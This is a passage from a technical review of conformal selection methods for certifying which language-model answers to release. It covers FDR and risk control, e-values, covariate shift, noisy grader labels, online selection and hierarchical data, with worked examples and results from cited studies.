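This is the BH estimate of the FDR with losses in place of error counts. A larger ℓ adds to the total loss directly, but it can also tighten the cut-off and so remove calibration losses from the total. The worst case is therefore not always ℓ = 1. Bai and Jin give an algorithm that finds the exact minimum without trying a grid of values.

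### Recovering conformal selection

With yes-or-no losses, the rule for limiting the expected loss from release is *p* ≤ α, as in conformal selection. When SCoRE limits the average loss in a batch, its worst-case step can make it stricter than conformal selection.

The earlier batch of ten answers, with 99 calibration answers and a 10% target, illustrates this if eight wrong calibration answers, rather than nine, score at least as high as the eighth new answer. BH still releases seven answers, because the eighth has a p-value of 0.09, above its limit of 0.08. With ℓ = 1, each of the seven has *E* = 100/7, or about 14.3, the minimum e-BH requires to release seven answers. With ℓ = 0, the cut-off loosens enough to include the eighth new answer and all eight wrong calibration answers, and *E* falls to 100/8 = 12.5. SCoRE uses the smaller value and releases nothing.

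Using only ℓ = 1 fixes this. The condition E[*L* × *E*] ≤ 1 still holds, because 1 is the true loss of a wrong answer, and a correct answer has *L* = 0, which makes *L* × *E* zero whatever the value of *E*. Bai and Jin prove that e-BH then releases exactly the same answers as conformal selection. Searching over both possible losses, 0 and 1, would not fix the problem, since ℓ = 0 caused it in the example.

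The worst-case search is still necessary for graded losses, but *boosting* can recover some of the lost power. The operator divides every e-value in the batch by the same random number between 0 and 1 before running e-BH. Bai and Jin prove that this preserves the limit, and it never releases fewer answers. In the example, boosting would release the seven answers whenever the random number is at most 0.875. A variant draws a separate random number for each answer.

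### Which answers to release first

Some answers are more useful than others. A laboratory may prefer drug candidates unlike those it already has, and a hospital may care most about predictions for patients with long stays. Let *l* be an answer's expected loss given the available signals, and *r* the expected value of releasing it. Bai and Jin prove that, in large samples, two different rankings maximize the total value released, in both cases starting with the lowest number:

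- *l*/*r* under a limit on the expected loss from release;
- (*l* − α)/*r* under a limit on the average loss per released answer.

If all answers have the same value, both rankings order them by expected loss. Otherwise the rankings can disagree, as in this example with α = 0.10.

| Report | Expected loss *l* | Value *r* | *l*/*r* | (*l* − α)/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.12 | 1 | 0.120 | 0.02 |
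| B | 0.30 | 4 | 0.075 | 0.05 |

Under a fixed budget for total loss, report B is the better choice because it uses less of the budget per unit of value. Under a limit on average loss, each released report raises the total loss allowed by 0.10. Report A then uses only 0.02 of the allowance left over from safer reports, while B uses 0.20, or 0.05 per unit of value. All reports with an expected loss below 0.10 should be released, since they add value and increase the spare allowance.

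In practice, the operator must estimate *l* and *r*, and poor estimates can reduce the value released. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) notes that Bai and Jin give no finite-sample lower bound on usefulness.

### Graded errors in chest X-ray reports

Bai and Jin tested SCoRE on chest X-ray reports from the same generator that Gui and colleagues had built for Conformal Alignment. They used 100 of 600 cases to tune the uncertainty signals. In each of 100 runs, they randomly split the other 500 into 200 for training, 100 for calibration and 200 for testing. Random forests predicted the loss and the value of each report from 12 of these signals.

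The loss compared the 14 CheXbert labels of the generated report with those of the radiologist's report. Each mismatch added 1 point if the radiologist had marked the finding as present, and half a point otherwise. Missing a real finding therefore added twice as much as reporting an absent one. Bai and Jin rescaled the total to lie between 0 and 1.

Both measures of loss stayed close to their targets, and SCoRE released a useful number of reports with only 100 calibration cases. Boosting brought the average loss closer to the target and slightly increased the value released. Bai and Jin also tried a value that favoured reports with correct, definite statements over vague ones. Using this value in the ranking made no significant difference, probably because it hardly changed the order of the reports.

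The loss in this test is still crude. It gives all 14 findings the same weight, so a missed lung lesion counts as much as an unmentioned catheter. The labels do not record size, so reporting an 8 cm tumour as 4 cm would not increase the loss. Two false alarms add as much to the loss as one missed finding. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) describes the general problem that a single number can penalize significant and insignificant errors equally. *CRIMSON* (2026) proposes a finer measure that weights errors by their clinical consequences and gives partial credit. An operator could rescale this measure and use it as the loss.

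However, experts may not agree on the weights. *RadMatch* (2026) used a language model to insert errors meant to be clinically significant into body CT reports. Across 600 readings, radiologists logged 1,582 errors and rated only 29% of them significant. They disagreed more about which errors were significant than about which errors existed.

Even if everyone agrees on the weights, the average loss can be low when one of the errors is grave. If 19 released reports are harmless and one has a loss of 1, the average loss is only 0.05. An operator mainly worried about grave errors may do better with a yes-or-no rule that counts only grave errors.

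### Comparison with concentration bounds

In simulations, Bai and Jin compared SCoRE with methods that estimate the loss at each cut-off and add a safety margin. The margin comes from a concentration inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. They used six combinations of artificial data and loss, with 1,000 calibration cases, 100 test cases and targets from 5% to 50%. All the methods kept the loss within the target, but those with the safety margin released far fewer cases than SCoRE.

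SCoRE's expected loss from release was close to the target throughout. Without boosting, its average loss per released case was often well below the target, and boosting closed most of that gap. Ranking by predicted loss alone released more cases but less total value than ranking that also took value into account. The difference was clearest for a loss that changed smoothly with the outcome.

The size of the safety margin explains much of the low release rate. One baseline used Hoeffding's inequality with 101 candidate cut-offs. For the expected loss from release, its margin with 1,000 calibration cases is

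√(ln(202/δ)/2000),

where δ is the permitted chance of failure. This exceeds 0.05 for every possible δ, so at a 5% target the method cannot release anything, even if every calibration case has a loss of zero.

These baselines aim for a stronger guarantee than SCoRE's, because their limit is meant to hold for most calibration sets and not just on average. The comparison also makes that guarantee look more restrictive than it needs to be, because much of the margin is a correction for testing all 101 cut-offs at once. A scan like Kotte's, which stops at the first failure, doesn't need this correction. At 95% confidence, it would reduce the margin from 0.064 to 0.039, which leaves some room to release answers at a 5% target.

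## The error in one particular batch, and targets changed after seeing the data

A limit on the false discovery rate (FDR) applies to the average share of wrong answers over repetitions. The share in one batch, called the false discovery proportion (FDP), can be well above that limit. Suppose a method releases 20 answers, each with an independent 10% probability of being wrong. On average two are wrong, but about 13% of batches contain at least four wrong answers. The share varies less in larger batches. With 200 such answers, chance alone would almost never produce 40 or more errors.

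Conformal selection adds another source of variation, because all the new answers share one calibration set.

### How a shared calibration set links the errors

An answer's oracle p-value gives its position among the calibration answers, and computing it requires knowing the answer's true label. The *n* calibration answers leave *n* + 1 gaps, and the first new answer is equally likely to fall into any of them, splitting that gap in two. The second new answer then has *n* + 2 equally likely places, two of them in the gap where the first one fell, so new answers tend to cluster. Gazin, Blanchard and Roquain (2023), in *Transductive conformal inference with adaptive scores*, proved that a whole batch follows this pattern, known as a Pólya urn. The urn starts with *n* + 1 balls of different colours, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour.

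The link between any two answers is weak, but it adds up over a batch. Suppose an operator applies a fixed p-value cut-off of 0.05 to 500 new answers, and about 25 wrong answers pass on average. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of that number would be 4.9. Song, Jin and Candès (2026) derive the exact variance for a shared calibration set in *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference*. Their formula gives a standard deviation of 6.0 with 999 calibration answers and 11.9 with 99. In large samples, sharing the set multiplies the variance by (*n* + *m*)/*n*, as Gazin (2024) shows for prediction sets in *Asymptotics for conformal inference*, so the variance doubles when the calibration set and the batch are the same size.

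A larger batch does not remove this variation. With 99 calibration answers and the same cut-off, the joint error averages 5% over calibration sets, but it exceeds 7.5% for about one set in eight. An operator with such a set will have the same excess in every batch that reuses it. Bates and colleagues found a similar problem in outlier detection: at a nominal false positive rate of 1%, the actual rate exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of calibration sets, even with 1,600 calibration points. The number of correct selections also varies. *Beyond Validity* reports that, in its simulations of anomaly detection, power can differ by tens of percentage points between calibration samples of the same size.

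If the operator learned the label of each answer before the next one arrived, and added it to the calibration set, the p-values would be independent, as Angelopoulos and colleagues explain. Few operators who use the method to reduce checking could do that. For outlier detection, Bates and colleagues offer a stricter p-value that is valid for all but a fraction δ of calibration sets, but it makes selection harder when the set is small. With 99 calibration cases and δ = 10%, it raises the smallest possible p-value from 0.010 to at least 0.023. At a 5% target, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) can then select answers only if it selects at least 46% of the batch, compared with 20% for the ordinary p-value.

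### Why the operator cannot simply try a looser target

An operator who sets α at 5% and can release hardly any answers will be tempted to try 10%. The false discovery rate guarantee holds at either level if the operator chose that level in advance, but it does not cover a level chosen because of the results.

Raising the target after seeing the data can make the reported level much lower than the actual error rate. In the earlier example of a useless score and a model that is wrong half the time, BH releases at least one answer in one batch in ten at a 5% target, in two out of ten at 10%, and so on. Suppose the operator starts at 5% and raises α by five percentage points until BH releases an answer. The final level is equally likely to be 5%, 10%, or any other step up to 50%, so the operator reports 27.5% on average. But on average half of the released answers are wrong, whatever level the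 operator reports.

The operator loosens α in exactly the batches where BH would have released no answers. Each of those batches would have contributed a zero to the average that defines the FDR, but the operator now releases answers from it, and half of them are wrong.

### A bound that holds for every cut-off

Song and colleagues solve this problem with a curve that gives an upper bound on the FDP in the particular batch. With probability at least 1 − δ, the curve lies above the true FDP at every p-value cut-off at once. The operator can therefore inspect the whole curve, choose a cut-off for any reason, and still report the bound at that cut-off.

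The main difficulty is that the operator knows neither which new answers are wrong nor how many there are. The proof avoids this by counting the oracle p-values of all *m* new answers, right and wrong. A wrong answer's oracle p-value is never larger than its usual one. The number of wrong answers that pass a cut-off *t* is therefore at most the number of oracle p-values that are *t* or less. The operator can see neither number, but the distribution of the second depends only on *n* and *m*, so a computer can simulate it:

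1. Draw *n* + *m* random numbers between 0 and 1. Treat the first *n* as calibration scores and compute the p-values of the other *m*.
2. Let *F*(*t*) be the share of these p-values that are *t* or less. Find the largest value of (*F*(*t*) − *t*)/√(*t*(1 − *t*)) for *t* between 0.01 and 0.99.
3. Repeat this *B* times, add one infinite value to the results as a precaution, and let *T* be their (1 − δ) quantile.
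4. Set the envelope to *G*(*t*) = *t* + *T*√(*t*(1 − *t*)), with a maximum of 1. Below 0.01 it keeps its value at 0.01, and above 0.99 it is 1.

If *R*(*t*) answers pass the cut-off, the limit on the FDP is *mG*(*t*)/*R*(*t*). This is BH's estimate of the FDR, *mt*/*R*(*t*), with *G*(*t*) in place of *t*. The limit is valid because the real batch is one more draw from the simulated distribution, so its result is equally likely to have any rank among the *B* + 1 results, as in the card game from the first section. With *B* = 99 and δ = 10%, the probability that the envelope holds is between 90% and 91%.

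Counting the correct answers as well loosens the limit only a little with the clipped score, which places them after all the wrong ones and so makes their oracle p-values too large to pass a strict cut-off. Song and colleagues also tighten the limit by noting that a looser cut-off cannot add more errors than released answers. If at most 10 of the first 150 released answers are wrong, at most 20 of the first 160 can be, even if the envelope alone would allow 30.

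### How tight the bound is

Gazin and colleagues had already used a concentration inequality to derive a bound for all cut-offs, but for outlier detection. Their bound adds the same margin to *t* at every cut-off, although the number of errors varies much less at strict cut-offs. The simulated envelope has a narrower margin at strict cut-offs, where operators usually need it.

Suppose there are 999 calibration answers and 500 new ones, and BH with a 10% target releases 250 of the new ones at a p-value cut-off of 0.05. The table compares the limits at δ = 10%. The value for the simulated envelope is a large-sample approximation.

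| Limit | Wrong answers | Share of the release |
|---|---|---|
| BH estimate, an average with no confidence level | 25 | 10% |
| 90% limit for this cut-off alone, if fixed in advance | 33 | 13% |
| 90% limit for all cut-offs, simulated envelope | about 42 | about 17% |
| 90% limit for all cut-offs, concentration inequality | 62 | 25% |

BH picks its cut-off from the data, so the limit of 33 does not apply to that cut-off. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a limit for all cut-offs can be too cautious at the one BH picks, and they leave a tighter limit to future work.

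They tested the method on the 30,060 drug-target pairs that Jin and Candès had used. They trained a small neural network on 20% of the pairs, calibrated on another 20% and tested on the rest. A pair counted as a success if its binding affinity was above the 80th percentile of the training pairs with the same target. With δ = 10%, the limit stayed above the true FDP at every cut-off in 92 of 100 runs. In a simulated outlier test, it did so in 96 of 100.

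Another test imitated an analyst who wants to select at least 5% of the test pairs, or about 900. The analyst starts BH at 5% and raises α in steps of five percentage points until the selection is large enough. The true FDP was higher than the final α but stayed below the simulated limit. The older bound would have been of little use here. With about 6,000 calibration pairs and 18,000 test pairs, its margin alone is 364 errors at every cut-off, or 40% of a selection of 900. The simulated envelope's margin is roughly 75 errors at a cut-off of 0.01.

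### Choosing the number of releases afterwards

In April 2026, *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* proposed a different solution based on e-values. The method ranks the new answers and reports an error level for the best one, the best two, and so on. The operator can choose any point on this list. For example, an operator who needs at least 50 answers could choose the lowest error level that provides them. An operator could also choose the point that maximizes the estimated number of correct releases.

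The method uses a positive score *S* that is high for answers likely to be correct, and it gives correct calibration answers a score of almost zero. Apart from that tiny contribution, the e-value *E* of a new answer satisfies

1/*E* = (1 + sum of *Sᵢ*/*S* over the wrong calibration answers) / (*n* + 1),

where *S* is the new answer's score and *Sᵢ* is that of a wrong calibration answer. The reported level for the best *k* answers is *m*/(*kE*), with the *E* of the *k*-th answer.

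This formula is the conformal p-value with a different way of counting wrong calibration answers. A wrong answer that scores at least as high as the new one counts as at least one error, and a lower-scoring one, which the p-value ignores, counts as a fraction of an error. This means 1/*E* is never smaller than the p-value, and the reported level is never lower than the α at which BH would release the same answers. So at any fixed target, the method cannot release more answers than ordinary conformal selection with the same ranking.

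How much it loses depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. The scores in the experiments were the odds of being correct, raised to a power of 3 for artificial data and usually 50 for real data. With a power of 3, a wrong calibration answer at 80% confidence counts as 0.09 errors against a new answer at 90%, but one at 95% counts as 9.4 errors. With a power of 50, the wrong answer at 95% counts as more than 10¹⁶ errors, so no new answer at 90% could have a useful e-value. This could be a serious weakness for language models, which are sometimes very confident in wrong answers.

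### What the reported level means

The guarantee is

E[FDP / reported level] ≤ 1.

Let α̂ be the reported level. By the same argument as for e-BH, FDP/α̂ is at most the average oracle e-value in the batch. That average has expected value 1 and does not depend on α̂, so the operator may choose α̂ after seeing the data. In the example with the useless score, where the operator kept raising α, FDP/α̂ averages 2.9.

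The algorithm also caps the reported level at 100%, which the proof does not cover. Suppose there is one calibration answer and one new answer, both wrong, with scores of 1 and 3 in random order. The new answer's e-value is 1.5 or 0.5, so the uncapped level is 67% or 200%. If the operator releases the answer either way, the ratio of the actual error rate to the reported level is 1.5 or 0.5, which averages 1. Capping the 200% level at 100% raises the average to 1.25. An operator can avoid this by releasing nothing when the level reaches 100%.

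Even without the cap, batches with a reported level of 5% need not have an FDR of 5%. *Beyond Fixed False Discovery Rates* describes the average reported level as approximately an upper limit on the FDR, but this holds only if the level varies little between batches. Suppose half the batches have a reported level of 10% and no errors, and the other half have a reported level of 40% and an FDP of 80%. The ratio of FDP to reported level averages 1, yet the FDR is 40% and the average reported level is 25%. As the calibration set and the batch both grow, the FDP becomes unlikely to exceed the reported level by more than any fixed margin.

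The experiments covered artificial data, job placements, musk molecules and space shuttle sensor readings. The average ratio exceeded 1 for a baseline that reported the BH level chosen afterwards, but not for the e-value method. The e-value method always met the minimum number of selections when the task required one, whereas conformal selection at the same average level often fell short. The larger selections sometimes contained more errors, most clearly in the musk data. A version of the simultaneous bound was more conservative than the e-value method, as expected, because the bound must hold for most individual batches.

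### Which guarantee to use, and the evidence on language models

The simulated bound is the better choice for a single important batch, such as a dataset that a laboratory will build on for years, because it limits the FDP in that batch with a stated confidence. The e-value method suits an operator who handles many batches, needs a different number of releases each time, and can accept a guarantee on average. Neither method solves the problem of reusing a calibration set. The simulated bound's 90% confidence is over random draws of both the calibration set and the batch, so if an unlucky calibration set is reused, the bound may fail for many batches in a row.

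Neither paper tests its method on language-model answers. The simulated bound should carry over easily because it depends only on ranks, although an operator would have to break ties between rounded confidence scores at random. The e-value method needs testing more than the bound does, because its power depends on how extreme the scores of wrong answers are.

*E-Scores for (In)Correctness Assessment of Generative Model Outputs* (Dhillon, Pandeva and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test on language models. It uses similar e-values to let the user choose α for each prompt after seeing the scores, but it concerns a different error, which is keeping any incorrect response to that prompt. For a prompt with one complete answer, the method therefore gives a version of a limit on the joint error in which α can be chosen after seeing the scores.

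Dhillon and colleagues tested the method on mathematical solutions from 12 open models, in which human experts had marked the first wrong step, and on answers from 17 models that GPT-4 had rated for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. Over 100 random splits, the average ratio of error to the chosen α was at most 1 with e-values. With p-values, it exceeded 1 unless the method withheld everything. When they capped α at 1 or less, e-values retained fewer correct responses than p-values did.

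## When the calibration data or the correctness labels mislead

Conformal selection assumes that new answers resemble the calibration answers and that the calibration labels are right. It also needs a batch of questions at once, and its guarantee covers the batch as a whole, not each subject in it. Statisticians have proposed remedies for applications that don't meet these conditions, but each remedy adds its own assumptions.

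### When the questions change

Suppose an operator labels 1,000 answers, 900 to easy questions and 100 to hard ones, and half of each group scores 0.9 or more. Among these high-scoring answers, 9 of the 450 to easy questions (2%) and 10 of the 50 to hard questions (20%) are wrong, for an overall error rate of 3.8%. If a new batch has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and each group has the same share of high-scoring answers and the same error rate among them as before, 11% of the new answers that score 0.9 or more will be wrong.

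The ordinary p-value does not reflect this change. A new answer that scores exactly 0.9 gets *p* = (1 + 19)/1001 = 0.020. Half the batch scores at least that high, so the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) estimates a false discovery rate (FDR) of 0.020/0.5 = 4%, which is below the 5% target, and releases that half.

Jin and Candès (2023), in *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values*, correct for such changes by weighting the calibration answers. The weight *w* of a prompt is the frequency of its kind in the new batch divided by its frequency in the calibration set. Here it is 50/10 = 5 for hard questions and 50/90 = 5/9 for easy ones. With the clipped score, the weighted p-value is

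*p* = (*w* of the new prompt + total *w* of wrong calibration answers scoring at least as high) / (*w* of the new prompt + total *w* of all calibration answers).

The 19 wrong answers now have a total weight of 9 × 5/9 + 10 × 5 = 55, while the total for the calibration set is still 1,000. A hard new answer with a score of 0.9 gets *p* = 60/1005 = 0.060, and an easy one gets 0.056. The estimated FDR rises to about 12%, so BH has to use a stricter cut-off.

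Weighting also makes the calibration set less informative, because 100 hard answers carry half of the weight. The smallest possible p-value for a hard answer is 5/1005, five times the unweighted minimum. At a 5% target, BH can release a hard answer only if it releases at least 10% of the batch, compared with 2% without weighting.

As with the weighted p-values discussed earlier, BH is not guaranteed to control the FDR in general here, because the same calibration weights can make one p-value smaller and others larger. Jin and Candès find that this is most likely when the weights and nonconformity scores are negatively correlated. They prove that BH controls the FDR as the calibration set grows without limit if the weights are bounded, but this result does not cover finite calibration sets.

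For finite sets, Jin and Candès propose Weighted Conformalized Selection. Like OptCS, it runs BH once for each new answer to find the limit for that answer's weighted p-value, treating the answer as a wrong calibration answer during the run. It then removes some of the answers that pass. The method keeps the FDR within the target if the data are independent and the operator knows the weights.

An operator knows the weights exactly only if the cases to label were selected with known probabilities. Jin and Candès did this in their drug tests by making molecules with higher predicted activity more likely to enter the calibration set. Otherwise the operator has to estimate the weights, for example by training a classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. The classifier needs no correctness labels, but its training prompts must come from outside both the calibration set and the new batch. If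 every estimated weight is within a factor γ of the true one, the FDR is at most γ² times the target. For a 5% target, this bound is 7.2% when γ is 1.2 and 20% when γ is 2.

Weights also cannot make up for missing data. If the calibration set contains no hard questions, there is nothing to give more weight to.

### Changes that weights cannot repair

Weighting assumes that the chance of a correct answer to a given kind of prompt stays the same. Suppose the provider updates the model, and the error rate among high-scoring answers to hard questions rises from 20% to 40%. The prompts have not changed, so every weight is 1 and the p-values stay as they were despite the extra errors. The assumption also fails if the facts change, so that last year's correct answer to a question about the current prime minister is now wrong, or if the weights use features too coarse to show that the new "hard"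 questions are harder than the old ones.

Even changing the instructions around the same questions can push the error rate above the limit. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a cut-off for Qwen3-4B on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, with a 10% limit on selective risk (the error rate among released answers). When they kept that cut-off but switched to a template that asked for step-by-step reasoning, 20.3% of the released answers were wrong. With a template in formal academic language, the error rate was 7.8%. Recalibrating on the reasoning template lowered its error rate to 6.7%, but the share of answers released fell from 67% to 36%.

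A cut-off can fail just as badly on a different dataset. Kotte tested 16 transfers of fixed cut-offs between datasets where the model's error rate exceeded the target, and the selective risk was above the target in 14 of them. Adaptive conformal inference, which adjusts the cut-off after each labelled answer, also missed the target in 14 of 16 at all seven step sizes tested. It helped when the data changed gradually, reducing violations from 60% to 4% in one test. A stricter monitor with access to every label certified none of the 16 transfers, which was the safe result.

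The general remedy is to label new answers, and a few hundred may be enough. When Salem and colleagues moved Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from MMLU-Pro to an easier test, ARC Challenge, the method released nothing at a 10% limit with 25 labelled ARC answers. It released 28% of the answers with 50 labels, 56% with 100, and 70% with 500.

### What the labels measure

The guarantee limits only what the correctness rule counts as errors, and a rule can accept false answers. Gui and colleagues counted a trivia answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score against the reference was at least 0.3. If the reference is "the Battle of Hastings" and the model answers "the Battle of Bosworth", three of the four words match in order, so the score is 0.75 and the wrong battle counts as correct.

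The rule for X-ray reports, which requires agreement on at least 12 of 14 CheXbert labels, has a similar weakness. Most findings are absent in most patients, so a report can reach 12 matches largely by not mentioning them. A report that describes a normal chest can count as correct for a patient whose only abnormality is a collapsed lung.

Suppose 5% of the released answers are wrong according to the rule, and 10% of those it marks correct are really wrong. If every answer marked wrong is indeed wrong, the true error is

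0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 14.5%.

A stricter target would not correct for false answers labeled as correct. If the share of false answers among those marked correct stayed at 10%, the true error rate would be 10% even with a measured error rate of zero.

Many operators now use a language model as the grader. It can recognize a correct answer in different words, which ROUGE-L often cannot, but it also makes mistakes. Two studies tested the effect of label errors by flipping calibration labels at random, and both found that the methods became more conservative. *SCOPE* (2026) presents a method that decides which verdicts to accept from a model that compares pairs of answers. With up to 20% of the labels flipped, the error rate among accepted verdicts stayed below the 10% limit and fell as the noise increased. At 20% noise, many configurations accepted almost nothing. In Salem and colleagues' test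 with Qwen3-4B, flipping 5% of the labels reduced the share of answers released from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% reduced it to 8.5%.

Random flips have this effect because most answers are correct. They turn many correct answers into apparent errors, some with very high scores, and hide only a few real errors. *Robust Conformalized Selection with Noisy Responses* (Yu, Wei and Jing, 2026) proves a version of this for large samples, for a procedure that makes the same selections as conformal selection. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and 10% of the labels are flipped, the measured error rate is 18%. At a 5% target, the true FDR is then below 5% × 10/18, or 2.8%, as long as wrong answers tend to score lower than correct ones.

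Those results offer little reassurance about a model grader, because its mistakes are unlikely to be random. A grader that accepts whatever sounds plausible will mostly miss confident, well-written errors, which conformal selection needs labeled as errors in the calibration set. Yu and colleagues simulated a comparable bias with numerical outcomes. The FDR rose well above the target when the recorded outcomes were too high on average, as with a lenient grader, and the method lost much of its power when they were too low. Even noise that averaged zero reduced power by more than 20%.

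Their correction changes how much each apparent error counts. A calibration answer marked wrong counts as

(chance that such an answer is wrong) / (chance that it is marked wrong).

If 2% of answers are wrong and 10% of the correctness labels are flipped at random, 11.6% of answers are marked wrong. Each apparent error then counts as 0.17 of a real one, which is the true error rate divided by the rate marked wrong. If a lenient grader instead catches only half of the real errors and makes no other mistakes, each error it catches counts as 2. This correction is impossible for a kind of error that the grader never catches, because the rate marked wrong is zero and can't be divided by.

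The guarantee for this correction holds only in large samples, and the operator has to estimate both chances well. Yu and colleagues suggest learning the grader's error rates from a small set of clean labels. This is straightforward if the grader's mistakes depend only on whether the answer is correct, but a grader that misses mainly plausible errors violates that assumption. The correction also needs a good estimate of each answer's probability of being correct, which ordinary conformal selection does not need. Labels flipped at random at a known rate are easier to handle. If 10% of labels are flipped, a true error of 5% corresponds to a measured error of 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 14%, so the operator can set the target to 14%.

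Most operators would be safer having people grade a random sample of the released answers and comparing their verdicts with the automatic grader's. Sampling from the released answers matters because a grader that is accurate overall can still be poor on answers the model is confident about.

### Answers that arrive one at a time

BH needs the whole batch, and running it again after each new answer can reverse earlier decisions. *Online Conformal Selection with Accept-to-Reject Changes* gives a two-answer example with a 10% target. The first answer has a p-value of 0.10 and passes on its own. When the second arrives with a p-value of 0.20, the limits for the pair become 0.05 and 0.10, and BH releases neither, although a user may already have acted on the first answer.

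The method in that paper replaces the BH limit α*k*/*m* with α*k*γₜ for the *t*-th answer. The operator fixes γ₁, γ₂ and so on in advance, and they add up to at most 1. After each new answer, the method finds the largest *k* for which at least *k* of the answers so far meet their limits. This *k* never falls, so a released answer stays released, and a withheld one may be released later. If the data are exchangeable, the FDR among all answers released so far is at most α at every step.

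In a test on TriviaQA with LLaMA-2-13B-chat, 400 calibration answers and 200 new ones, the average error stayed within each target at all four steps checked. The default sequence starts at γ₁ = 0.01, and each number is 1% smaller than the one before. With a 10% target and *k* = 100, the p-value limit for the 200th answer is about 0.014, compared with 0.05 under BH. For the 1,000th answer it is at most 0.00004, far below 1/401, the smallest p-value that 400 calibration answers allow without random tie-breaking. The sequence therefore suits a few hundred answers but not a service that runs indefinitely. A slower decline would make later answers easier to release and the first ones harder.

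A chatbot usually can't wait to see whether it may release an answer later. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, describe a procedure called e-LOND in which every decision is immediate and final. It releases the *t*-th answer if its e-value is at least 1/αₜ, where

αₜ = αγₜ × (number of answers released before + 1).

The proof resembles the one for e-BH. If the method releases a wrong answer at step *t*, that answer adds at most 1/(number released before + 1) to the false discovery proportion at that step and every later one. Because *Eₜ* ≥ 1/αₜ, this amount is at most αγₜ*Eₜ*. The e-value of a wrong answer contributes at most 1 on average, so step *t* contributes at most αγₜ to the FDR, and all the steps together contribute at most α. The argument holds under any dependence between the answers.

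Xu and Ramdas also convert weighted conformal p-values into e-values so that e-LOND can handle a known change in the mix of cases. On the HIV molecules, with a very loose false discovery rate target of 50%, plain e-LOND had the lowest power of the methods tested because nearly all of its e-values fell short of the required level. A version that randomly relaxes that level had the highest power.

Many online procedures require independent p-values. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* presents a method that meets this requirement when the operator learns the true label after each decision. The method adds each newly labelled case to the calibration set. The operator can also use the new labels to improve the score.

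All of these guarantees limit the FDR of everything released so far, not the selective risk.

### Several questions about one document

Questions about the same document are not exchangeable with questions about other documents, because one misreading can make all the answers about a document wrong. Suppose a model misreads 10% of documents and answers every question about them wrongly, with its usual confidence. An operator labels 100 answers, 20 on each of five documents. There is a 59% chance that the model misread none of the five, in which case the calibration set contains no errors and every new answer gets a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. A question about a new document therefore has at least a 5.9% chance of getting a wrong answer with a p-value of about 0.01, although with valid p-values that chance would be at most 1%.

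Lee and Ren (2025), in *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values*, assume that groups are exchangeable with one another and that the cases within each group are also exchangeable. Here a group is a document with its questions. If the operator draws one random answer from each of *K* calibration documents, these answers and any single new answer are exchangeable, and the usual formula gives a valid p-value with *K* in place of *n*. In the example, the smallest possible p-value becomes 1/6 because there are five calibration documents.

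But the p-values of new answers about the same document can depend on one another in complicated ways, and Lee and Ren give an example in which BH far exceeds its target. They therefore use e-values. For a new answer about document *j*, the method chooses a score cut-off much as BH would, but it leaves all the answers about document *j* out of the count of new answers. Otherwise, a misread document with many confident answers could loosen its own cut-off. If the new answer passes, its e-value is

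*E* = (*K* + 1) / (1 + number of wrong sampled answers that pass),

and if it does not, *E* = 0. The operator then applies e-BH, which tolerates any dependence.

The internal cut-off can use a different target from the one e-BH uses, and Lee and Ren recommend 0.9α. If the cut-off also uses α, the e-values tend to lie almost exactly at the level e-BH requires, so a small disturbance can push them all below it and the method releases no answers.

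A second version uses every calibration answer and weights each one by 1 divided by the number of answers about its document. This avoids the random draw and gives more stable results, but it had lower power in simulations. With 200 calibration groups, both versions kept the FDR within the target. The version with the random draw released almost the same cases as applying BH to the corresponding p-values, a procedure that has no guarantee. Lee and Ren also tested their methods on income and blood-pressure data, but not on language models.

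When a language model answers questions about documents, the number of documents matters more than the number of questions. With *K* documents, no e-value can exceed *K* + 1. So with 100 documents and a 5% target, e-BH must release either nothing or at least about 20% of the batch, even if the operator has labelled thousands of answers. The method also assumes that the number of questions about a document is unrelated to how well the model answers them. Long documents could easily violate this assumption, since they may prompt more questions and be harder to read.

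### Errors concentrated in one subject

A method can have an acceptable average error rate and still serve some users poorly. If it releases 100 answers about law, 20 of them wrong, and 400 other answers, 5 of them wrong, its overall error rate is 5%, but its error rate on law questions is 20%.

The simplest remedy is to run conformal selection separately for each subject, using only that subject's calibration answers. A change in the mix of subjects then does no harm, provided that the distribution of questions within each subject stays the same. But 500 calibration answers split evenly over ten subjects leave 50 for each. At a 5% target, the method must then release either at least 39% of a subject's answers or none.

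Limiting the FDR within each subject also does not guarantee the same limit across all subjects combined. Suppose that, for each of two subjects, the method releases only wrong answers in 5% of batches and no answers in the rest. Each subject then has an FDR of 5%. If the releases for the two subjects are independent, the method releases wrong answers for at least one subject in 9.75% of batches, so the combined FDR is 9.75%.

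Salem and colleagues tested separate cut-offs for groups of questions on language models, but to control the selective risk rather than the FDR. Their method arranges the groups in a tree, from all questions down to narrow categories, and uses the Clopper–Pearson bound to certify a cut-off for each group. It divides the permitted chance of failure by the number of groups so that all the risk limits hold together with 95% confidence. The method first compares a new question's score with the cut-off for its narrowest certified group. If the score is too low, the method tries the next broader group, whose cut-off is based only on calibration questions that did not pass the narrower groups' cut-offs.

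The strict form of this guarantee requires separate calibration data for each level of the tree. The experiments reused the same data at every level. This adds a small error on average, but the error could be large when there are few calibration answers.

The main experiment used ARC Challenge and a 10% error limit. The calibration set contained equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, but half of the test questions were hard. The first two columns of results show how often the test error exceeded the limit over 500 trials. The last two show the share of answers released when the calibration and test sets had the same mix of difficulty.

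| Model | Over 10%, one cut-off | Over 10%, a cut-off per difficulty level | Released, one cut-off | Released, full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47% | 0% | 84.9% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32% | 0% | 69.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15% | 11% | 29.4% | 8.4% |

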